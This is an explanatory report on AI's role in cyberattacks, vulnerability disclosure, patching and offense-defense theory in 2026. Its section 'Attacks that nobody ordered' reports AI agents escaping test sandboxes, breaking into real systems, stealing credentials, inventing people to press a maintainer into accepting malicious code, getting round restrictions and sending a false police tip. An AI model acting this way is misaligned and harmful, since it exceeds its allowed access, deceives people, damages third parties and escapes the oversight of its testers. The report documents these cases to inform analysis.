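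Other cases in the same report involved more victims or less automation. In late August, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, which is office print-management software. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, apparently with exploits that models had helped to write. Attackers already had exploits for both flaws before disclosure, so some of those organisations might have been breached even without AI. In other cases, intruders used freely available penetration-testing agents to carry out single steps of an attack on a US aerospace organisation and to scan organisations in Asia for flaws.

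AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the theft followed months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

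How much AI contributed to the theft is disputed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is mainly a warning about giving AI tools access to important systems, because an intruder can take over a tool just as they can take over an employee's account.

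The theft depended on AI only if the thieves could not have taken the money without the tool, and neither the size of the loss nor the FBI's attribution establishes that. If they had another way to take it, AI may only have saved them time. Even if they had no other way, that would not show that an AI system had planned or carried out the attack.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Some AI agents have attacked real systems by accident during tests. These cases should be considered separately because no criminal was involved and their number depends largely on how testers set up their experiments. They are also better documented, since the testers had records of what the agents did.

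In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and moved through its internal systems over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that the operator looked like "an autonomous agent framework", but not whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment while looking for the answers to ExploitGym, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The agents took internal credentials but did not alter any public models or datasets. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the break-in might have been attributed to an unknown attacker. It also happened before the November case that Google calls the first, so that case can be the first only among deliberate attacks.

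A few days later AISI discovered an incident in its own tests of seven models on simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long sequence, so they are not 19 independent events.

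In that sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. Some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only an alert person had prevented harm.

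AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The conditions do not fully explain what the agents did, though, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Even with complete records, AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

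This incident got more outside scrutiny than any of the criminal cases. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that the agent had broken its rules. AISI published a technical report, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent review.

Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cyber tests. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth occurred in January but was not discovered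 until August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. Most of those transcripts did not come from cyber tests, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which such tests go wrong.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, but one case still became public. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent an invented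 tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

### How common are these attacks?

The number of AI attacks depends on what counts as one. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Google found in May that attackers, like everyone else, mainly ask models for research and help with technical problems. Far fewer reports describe agents carrying out much of an intrusion, and Google has reported only one criminal system that it believes ran with no human involvement.

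An index of Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels for groups or operations. Some may refer to activity other than break-ins, since the company's 2025 report also covered job fraud and romance scams. The list includes only misuse that Anthropic noticed on its own models.

Many attacks that used AI probably go unrecognised, so the reported number is likely too low. A victim's logs may look the same whether a person or an agent carried out the attack, and careful attackers can run open-weight models and remove signs of AI from their code. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own accidental break-ins, even though it had the transcript.

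Because of publicity, however, the published cases make AI look more important in cybercrime than it is. An attack that used AI is more newsworthy than one that began with an old password, and AI companies and security firms both gain attention by announcing a "first". A theft can also become known as an AI attack when AI was used in only one of its many steps.

Published reports can overstate the share of attacks that use AI while also undercounting those attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI plays a large part in 100 out of 1,000 break-ins. Investigators recognise it in 20 of these and publish 15, along with 45 of the other 980 break-ins. Readers then see AI identified in 15 of 60 published cases, or 25%, when the true share is 10%. They also don't learn of AI's part in the other 85 attacks. Nobody knows the real numbers, so there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel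 out.

The reports are more useful for showing what attackers can now do than how often they do it. One well-supported case is enough to show that an attack is possible, but cases that came to light by chance can't be used to estimate how common it is, however many there are. In 2025 the most automated known campaign still needed a person to approve each major step, and by late 2026 Google had found a system built to work without one.

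## Records of disclosed flaws, exploited flaws and patching

Researchers can use public catalogues to measure change because the catalogues record flaws month after month, whereas attack reports come to light by chance. The CVE catalogue lists disclosed flaws. Much shorter lists contain only flaws that attackers have used, and the best-known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US agency CISA maintains.

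### What a CVE count measures

The number of entries in the CVE catalogue can rise simply because people are searching harder for flaws. If researchers spend a week searching the software in a library's card printer and find eight flaws that have been there since 2015, the catalogue gains eight entries, but the software is no weaker than it was a week earlier.

Schneier's *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) quoted an estimate that 3% of all critical bugs on record had come to light in the previous month. One reader replied that the bugs already existed and that people were now closing them faster than ever. Most of the flaws probably did already exist, but a flaw is closed only once users install the fix, and until then disclosure also helps attackers.

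The count also depends on who assigns CVE numbers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) links much of the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to three companies that began numbering flaws in WordPress plugins on a large scale. Attacks on a plugin flaw without a number do not appear in these statistics. Organisations also reserve numbers in advance, so a flaw's number does not show how many were published before it. CVE-2026-109618 was published on 21 October, but the year's total did not reach 100,000 until 13 November.

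Duplicate reports have a smaller effect on the count. A flaw should get one identifier however many people report it, so duplicates mainly add to the maintainers' work. They inflate the count only when nobody notices that two reports describe the same flaw.

To reduce this noise, Epoch AI (2026) counts only CVEs reported by 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft and Mozilla. Its figures are easier to compare over time but leave out most small projects. Disclosures were growing long before Mythos Preview appeared in April. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites CISA figures showing that annual submissions to the US government's vulnerability database rose 263% between 2020 and 2025.

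### Google's figures for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with known attacks. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose from 10.6 to 17.6.

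Attackers had used about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That share will probably rise, because they had had little time to use the flaws disclosed in August. Between 45,000 and 50,000 flaws were disclosed in 2025, which puts that year's share at roughly one in 350 to 400. The share has fallen only slightly, while the number of exploited flaws has grown by two-thirds.

The exploited flaws have also become more serious. Google rates a flaw "high risk" if attackers could use it reliably, usually on a wide scale, and do notable damage without overcoming major obstacles. It counted 28 exploited high-risk flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a rise from 2.3 to 9.4 a month. Exploited flaws with lower ratings stayed at about eight a month, so high-risk flaws account for the whole increase in exploited flaws.

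Google attributes most of the growth to N-days. Exploited zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Subtracting these from the totals suggests that exploited N-days more than doubled, from about 2.5 a month to 6.5, but accounted for only a little over half of the increase. Google thinks it "possible" that attackers are using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits. Xiao and colleagues' experiments make that plausible, but a count of exploited flaws can't show how attackers wrote the exploits.

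### Why the flaws AI finds look more dangerous

Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. This could mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws, but it could also result from where people choose to use it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of flaws in server software allow remote code execution, but only 15% of flaws in other software do. If 80% of the flaws AI teams find are in server software, 51% of all the flaws they find will allow remote code execution. If 25% of the flaws other researchers find are in server software, the figure will be 26%. This reproduces Google's gap almost exactly, even though both groups in the example are equally good at spotting dangerous flaws in any given program.

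Google thinks the choice of target largely explains the difference in risk, because research programmes assign AI agents to infrastructure and other sensitive code. The kind of flaw may matter too. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, which often let an attacker run code.

The risk ratings also make the gap look less alarming, because AI-found flaws were no more likely than others to be rated above medium risk. Google rated 39% of AI-found flaws low risk and 58% medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others, which leaves about 3% above medium in each group.

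All these comparisons depend on knowing which flaws AI found. CVE records have no standard field for this, and cloud companies often repair AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Google warns that public data therefore undercount AI's discoveries.

### Discovery is not exploitation

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, argue that the surge in disclosures has not produced a matching surge in attacks. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that CVEs are up 105% on a year earlier, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws are up 37%, after a 30% rise the year before. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release.

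The argument shows that twice as many disclosures need not mean twice as many attacks, but it does not show that the danger is stable. Defenders face the number of exploited flaws, not their share of all disclosures, and a 37% rise in that number is substantial. Figures taken soon after a release also miss later attacks. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release, but Talos reported that figure on the day the patches came out.

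VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is broader than CISA's and shows a similar trend. In the first half of 2026, CVEs rose 45% on the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%, to 495. VulnCheck also runs real, deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers. It saw attacks on these machines using 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA's catalogue, on which Talos relies, evidently omits many exploited flaws.

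VulnCheck's total is much higher than Google's partly because it includes flaws from earlier years. Of the 495 flaws, 148 (30%) had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation.

Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. VulnCheck considers this close to the 1.4% rate for all flaws and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited. But the two rates are not really comparable. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, whereas many of the AI-found flaws were new and had had less time to attract attackers. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

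### How soon attacks begin

VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. But the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

The security company Rapid7 reports much shorter times in its third-quarter figures, with attackers exploiting high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. VulnCheck's median of 80 days must describe a different set of flaws, and it is longer because VulnCheck's list includes many old ones. A company deciding how fast to patch a serious new flaw should plan for the shorter times.

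An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days.

### Has the flood peaked?

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that disclosures in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. In September, CISA had cited a projection of 96,000 for the whole year. Rosendahl's count had just passed 70,000 at the end of September. If that count is comparable with the one in *Bugmageddon?*, about 30,000 disclosures followed in six weeks, nearly twice August's rate.

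Four days before the total reached 100,000, The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Kernel patches could have peaked while the total kept growing, because the catalogue covers all kinds of software. CVEs also appear weeks or months after a researcher reports a flaw, so the count can keep rising after new reports have started to fall.

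Dontje also expects the surge to end, because most of the new flaws come from a backlog of old code, and past counts rose and then fell when researchers learned to find new types of flaw. Developers can also use AI to check new code before they release it. But better tools can find more flaws in code that has already been searched, as AISLE did with curl, which weakens this argument. Jason Clinton, a deputy security chief at Anthropic, reportedly expects a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months, and a single project's experience in November is not enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

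### The PHP flaws in October

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers patched two flaws that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

AI was only partly responsible for the discovery. An outside audit had pointed to one of the flaws in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's developers knew of no way to use it for remote code execution and feared that a fix would break other people's software, so work on one repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported both flaws and made the danger clear. OpenAI said that Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of them, according to *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026). Calif credited another researcher with the initial discovery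 and an exploit. OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws in their own audits.

The fix took 71 days from Calif's report, and secrecy broke down shortly before its release. Amazon logged an attempted exploit on 17 October but could not tell whether it would work, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Rumours spread on social media two days later. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, accused the software distributor Chainguard of releasing the repaired version early, on 21 October, before other users had it. Attackers could then have compared the old and new programs to find the flaws. The foundation had brought its own announcement forward by a day.

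*How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many sites went offline before the patches appeared. Companies and governments took down hundreds of sites that day, and the Wikimedia Foundation switched off some supporting services, according to *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (EconoTimes, 2026). Cloudflare saw exploitation attempts, but these shutdowns were precautions, so they reflect disruption caused by defensive action rather than damage by attackers.

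Many PHP systems will stay vulnerable because the patches cover only version 8.2 and later. An analysis by VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (15%) on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. The two figures may differ partly because the 15% is a minimum.

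### The Java flaw in November

On 17 November Oracle patched a memory error in Java, nicknamed Java4Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without a password. About 90% of the largest US companies use Java, a programming language. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers at Calif had again used AI to find the flaw.

The embargo held for longer than it had with PHP, so attackers had much less warning. *Oracle to Patch 11 Java Flaws Today* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an unconfirmed report of the flaw circulating on the day of the patch. That evening, CISA told organisations to patch immediately, starting with systems exposed to the internet (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug*).

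Silverman (2026), in *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations*, reports that researchers took over default test installations of several widely used business products. The takeovers show that the flaw could be exploited in real products, but they are not evidence that criminals had broken into anyone's servers or that owners had shut their servers down.

Java is also hard to patch because many programs contain their own copy. CISA therefore advised organisations to look for Java inside other companies' software. Log4j, a component with a severe flaw disclosed in 2021, posed the same problem. According to Dontje, defenders had to find out whether they used it before they could start protecting themselves.

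### More flaws than people can repair

Before June 2026, Microsoft's monthly releases covered about 100 flaws on average. The July release covered 622, a record at the time, and by October the number had more than doubled. Microsoft bundles most of its fixes, so customers do not have to install hundreds of separate patches, but they still have to test each bundle with their own software, restart machines and deal with anything that breaks. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

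Few open-source projects can hire enough people to keep up. Dontje thinks large companies can handle the pressure for now, while open-source projects are "getting flooded". Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, counted only 27 patches for 1,611 of Anthropic's findings by 21 July. Anthropic used a broader count for its November total of 629, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much repairs sped up.

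Researchers traditionally give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw. This deadline pressures companies that would otherwise ignore reports, but it works badly when a maintainer has hundreds of valid reports and no spare time. Publishing on schedule would then put users at greater risk of attack through unpatched flaws, while waiting would make the deadline meaningless. VulnCheck reported in the summer that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their deadlines and were still undisclosed.

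Bug bounties have a similar problem because they pay people to find flaws but not to fix them. Paying for discovery made sense when finding flaws was the scarce skill, but maintainers' time is now scarcer. The problem remains even when reports are accurate, as most now are at curl, which stopped paying rewards in February.

CISA has told US government agencies to prioritise flaws by risk and to patch them within as little as three days when factors such as known exploitation, easy automation and exposure to the internet make them urgent. It has also added a field to its public catalogue to mark flaws for which agencies must check whether an intruder has already got in, because a patch alone would not remove one. CVE numbers now routinely run to six digits, and Rosendahl warns organisations to check that their tools can read them.

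Setting priorities makes patching manageable. In August, when disclosures reached 10,740, Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) identified 73 flaws that organisations should fix first, 14% fewer than in July. But such lists depend partly on evidence of past attacks, so they can come too late for the first victims. Organisations also neglect old flaws. A third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's figures date from 2025 or earlier.

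### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA all had outages within about a week in mid-November. Hendrix and Faler, citing The Wall Street Journal, write that this suggests "the rush to patch is itself breaking things".

The explanation is plausible because a patch changes working software, and an organisation with three days to install it has less time to test it. PHP's developers put off a repair for this reason. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, so one bad update can disrupt many organisations at once.

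Timing alone is weak evidence that a patch caused an outage, because organisations that patch constantly will have most of their outages soon after a patch anyway. If a company installs security updates on five days out of seven, about 71% of its unrelated outages will fall on a day when it was patching. Large organisations also have outages in ordinary years, and outages at five well-known organisations in one week attract more attention than the same five spread over a month.

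The Java patch is unlikely to be the common cause, because CNBC was already reporting on the outages on 17 November, the day Oracle released the patch. The five organisations may each have had a different problem.

The organisations' own records would provide stronger evidence. They could show which change came just before each failure, whether removing it restored the service, and whether the organisation had skipped its usual tests. Comparing outage rates across many companies before and after the summer would show whether faster patching had made failures more common. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to suspect that hurried patching caused the November outages, but the link is unconfirmed.

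Organisations can reduce the risk from a faulty patch by installing it on a few machines first and watching for problems, but each day of testing lengthens the patch gap. The safest pace depends on how soon attackers are likely to have an exploit and how much harm an outage would do. An organisation may be justified in immediately shutting down a public website with a known, exploited flaw, as many PHP users decided to do in October. If the flaw is in a hospital system with no internet connection, several more days of testing may be justified.

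## Theories of whether attackers or defenders gain

The rush to patch software in 2026 was based on the assumption that finding and fixing flaws makes software safer. Researchers debated that assumption long before AI could find flaws, and predictions about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more are now based on the same arguments.

### Does finding flaws make software safer?

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the library's card printer that nobody else knows about. Publishing it with a patch protects everyone who installs the patch, but it also tells attackers how to harm everyone who doesn't. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it too. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, expressed this choice as an inequality. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

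*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, *S* is the harm from secret attacks before anyone notices, and *P* is the harm from attacks after the flaw becomes public. If public attacks would cause $100,000 of harm and secret ones would add $25,000, disclosure reduces expected harm only if *p* is above 80%.

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Rescorla looked for indirect evidence. If a program has few enough flaws that attackers and researchers keep finding the same ones, each fix should noticeably reduce the number left to find, and reports of new flaws should become less frequent as the program ages. Researchers call this depletion. Rescorla found only weak evidence of it in 1,391 flaws from a US government database. On the most favourable reading, half of a program's flaws would be found in about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent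 with no depletion.

Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, delaying disclosure has some value because most people would rather suffer harm later. Rescorla calculated that, with harm discounted at 3% a year, secret attacks would have to add about 12% to total harm before immediate disclosure was worthwhile.

Rescorla concluded that the security industry should put less effort into finding flaws and more into recovering from attacks and patching faster, though automatic discovery might still be worth the effort.

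The calculation assumes that people find flaws in random order. One critic objected on a mailing list that different people tend to find the same flaws. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question.

### The evidence from OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested for depletion with better data. Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program, so they traced each flaw back through the source code of OpenBSD, whose developers had long put security first. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws already present in a version released in May 1998 fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that about 68% of these old flaws had been found.

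Depletion was slow, however. The old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and the decline began later than *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had predicted from a smaller data set. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. It found that both programs became safer with age, but that recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

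Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, and reports can fall because researchers lose interest as well as because fewer flaws remain. Their 68% estimate also depends on the search methods of the time. A better method can find old flaws that earlier searches missed, as Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD in 2026, so the supply of flaws could have been shrinking slowly before then even though disclosures have surged since.

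### Few flaws or many?

Fixing a flaw makes more difference when a program has few of them. If a program has 20 serious flaws, fixing one removes 5% of an attacker's opportunities, and two people who each find five at random have about an 81% chance of finding at least one in common. If it has 20,000, fixing one removes only 0.005%, and the chance of overlap is about one in 800.

The discoveries of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether serious flaws are sparse in heavily examined code. Several teams found the same PHP flaws, which suggests that such flaws are sparse, or at least that modern tools search the same places. But AISLE found flaws in curl that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had missed. AI companies could better estimate how many flaws exist by comparing their sealed findings. If two tools each found 100 flaws in a program and ten were the same, the estimated total would be about 1,000,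 assuming the searches were independent. If the tools tend to find the same flaws, that estimate would be too low.

### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. In their model, if attackers find a share *a* of the flaws and defenders independently find and fix a share *d*, attackers are left with a share *a*(1 − *d*).

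When attackers and defenders find equal shares of a program's flaws, attackers have the most unfixed flaws to use if that share is 50%. In a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10%, attackers find ten and defenders will on average have fixed one of those, which leaves nine. If each side finds 50%, attackers are left with 25. If each side finds 90%, attackers find 90, but defenders will on average have fixed 81 of those, which again leaves nine.

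The argument applies to AI because better tools raise the share of flaws each side finds, even if nobody spends more. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered automated discovery in 2019 and thought its short-term effect was ambiguous. More searching could help attackers, but automated tools might also find the same flaws as each other, which would help defenders. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order and made equal effort, attackers would find no flaws that defenders had not also found.

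The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left, and that both sides search only once. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns, but only if defenders can cover nearly everything. They doubt that defenders can do this in missile defence, for example, so they expect larger arsenals on both sides to keep helping the attacker there.

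Percentages can also make the later stage look safer than it is, because an intruder may need only one flaw. Nine per cent is about two flaws when the total is 20 and 1,800 when it is 20,000.

### What slow patching does to the result

A fix protects only the machines that have installed it, and it can reveal a flaw that attackers had missed. Neither effect appears in the model, where a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. The table extends the 100-flaw example to a machine that never receives a patch.

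| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws on a fully patched machine | On an unpatched machine, if attackers use only their own finds | On an unpatched machine, if attackers also learn from every fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 99 |

An unpatched machine never reaches the later stage that favours defenders. If half of all machines are fully patched, the other half have no patches, and attackers learn from every fix, the average machine has 14 usable flaws at the first level of effort, 50 at the second and 54 at the third. Defenders' discoveries make the unpatched machines less safe, as Rescorla feared.

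The last column is a worst case because it assumes that attackers can turn every patch into a working exploit, which they cannot. But Mythos Preview has made exploits from Windows patches, so the assumption is much less far-fetched than it was in 2004, when Rescorla could cite only persistent rumours that attackers studied patches for this purpose.

### The debate in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Carlini and colleagues predicted much the same sequence as Garfinkel and Dafoe. They expected a "tumultuous" transition in which attackers might gain, followed by a lasting advantage for defenders, who would use models to fix bugs before releasing new code. They cited fuzzers, which are now a standard defensive tool, although people once feared they would mainly help attackers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the models that defenders would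 use. The comparison with fuzzers is also imperfect, because fuzzers find crashes but don't write exploits.

Mozilla has more reason for optimism than most software makers because it controls Firefox's code, pays people to repair it and can update most copies automatically. According to Xiao and colleagues, it has also moved its small releases from monthly to roughly weekly. Its 271 repairs in a single version show how quickly a well-staffed project can work, but not what share of Firefox's flaws remain. If equally thorough searches with ever stronger models found fewer and fewer serious flaws, that would be better evidence that few remain.

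Many products lack these advantages. Xiao and colleagues expect slowly updated industrial equipment, medical devices and internet-connected appliances to be in greater danger. Abandoned software is worse off, because there may be nobody to patch it. Carlini and colleagues advise companies to plan for a critical flaw in a program that they acquired with another business and no longer support. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, *d* is close to zero for such a program, so almost every flaw that attackers find remains exploitable.

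Organisations with weak defences may have been safer than their defences warranted, because skilled attackers were scarce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI threatens to remove this limit on attacks by replacing human labour at most stages of an attack.

New code also weakens the case that defenders will gain, because it brings new flaws. If programmers add 100 flaws to a product each year and defenders then fix half of all the flaws in it, the number left after each year's repairs will approach 100, however many there were at the start. If defenders fix 90% a year, it will approach about 11. If AI helps programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, both numbers double. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the supply of flaws, for instance by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent most memory errors. This would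 help even if patching stayed slow, but only for products that someone is willing to rewrite.

### Can extra layers offset more attacks?

The security company Irregular argues in *Offense at Scale* that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026) is more optimistic about organisations with several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions.

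If each layer of defense stops half the attempts that reach it, an intruder who has to get through ten layers succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. An eleventh layer halves the success rate, which cancels out a doubling in the number of attacks, and ten more layers cancel out a thousandfold increase. The number of attempts an attacker needs therefore grows exponentially with the number of layers.

This assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. If a layer stays broken once broken, each extra layer adds only a fixed number of attempts, and the defence depends on catching the intruder in time. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers. Each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through is below 5%, and doubling the detection rate cuts it to about one in 100 million.

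In Lohn's model, a patient attacker always gets through eventually if there is no detection. That fits the result on AISI's Zero Energy range, where nobody responded to the alarms. Lohn's numbers also depend on the layers being independent. One stolen administrator's password may defeat several layers at once, and 15 separate layers would be expensive and annoying to use. The model gives companies a good reason to invest in detection, but it can't be used to measure how safe a particular company is.

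Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found no single answer for all of cybersecurity. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, likewise predicts that the advantage will vary from tool to tool. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends comparing the two sides only for specific operations, goals and adversaries. AI could well make an automatically updated browser safer while making an old hospital device more dangerous.

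### Multiplying four estimates

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate the harm in money, which none of these theories does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the annual damage from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success.

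In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to $101 million, because the increases multiply. Errors in estimating the factors multiply too. If each factor could be anywhere between unchanged and tripled, the total could be anywhere between unchanged and 81 times as high.

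Murray and colleagues built nine risk models for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. To estimate an attack's chance of success, they split it into necessary steps and multiplied the chances of completing each one. They first used police and industry figures, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk without useful AI. Then they asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench.

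No data set links a benchmark score to the number of criminals or the size of a ransom, so this step relies on judgement. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round.

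The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so these estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. One expert's estimate was only a third of the starting value for a world without useful AI, which suggests a misunderstanding.

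Asking people about all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. Agreement among the five simulated experts is weak evidence that they are right, because they are all the same model.

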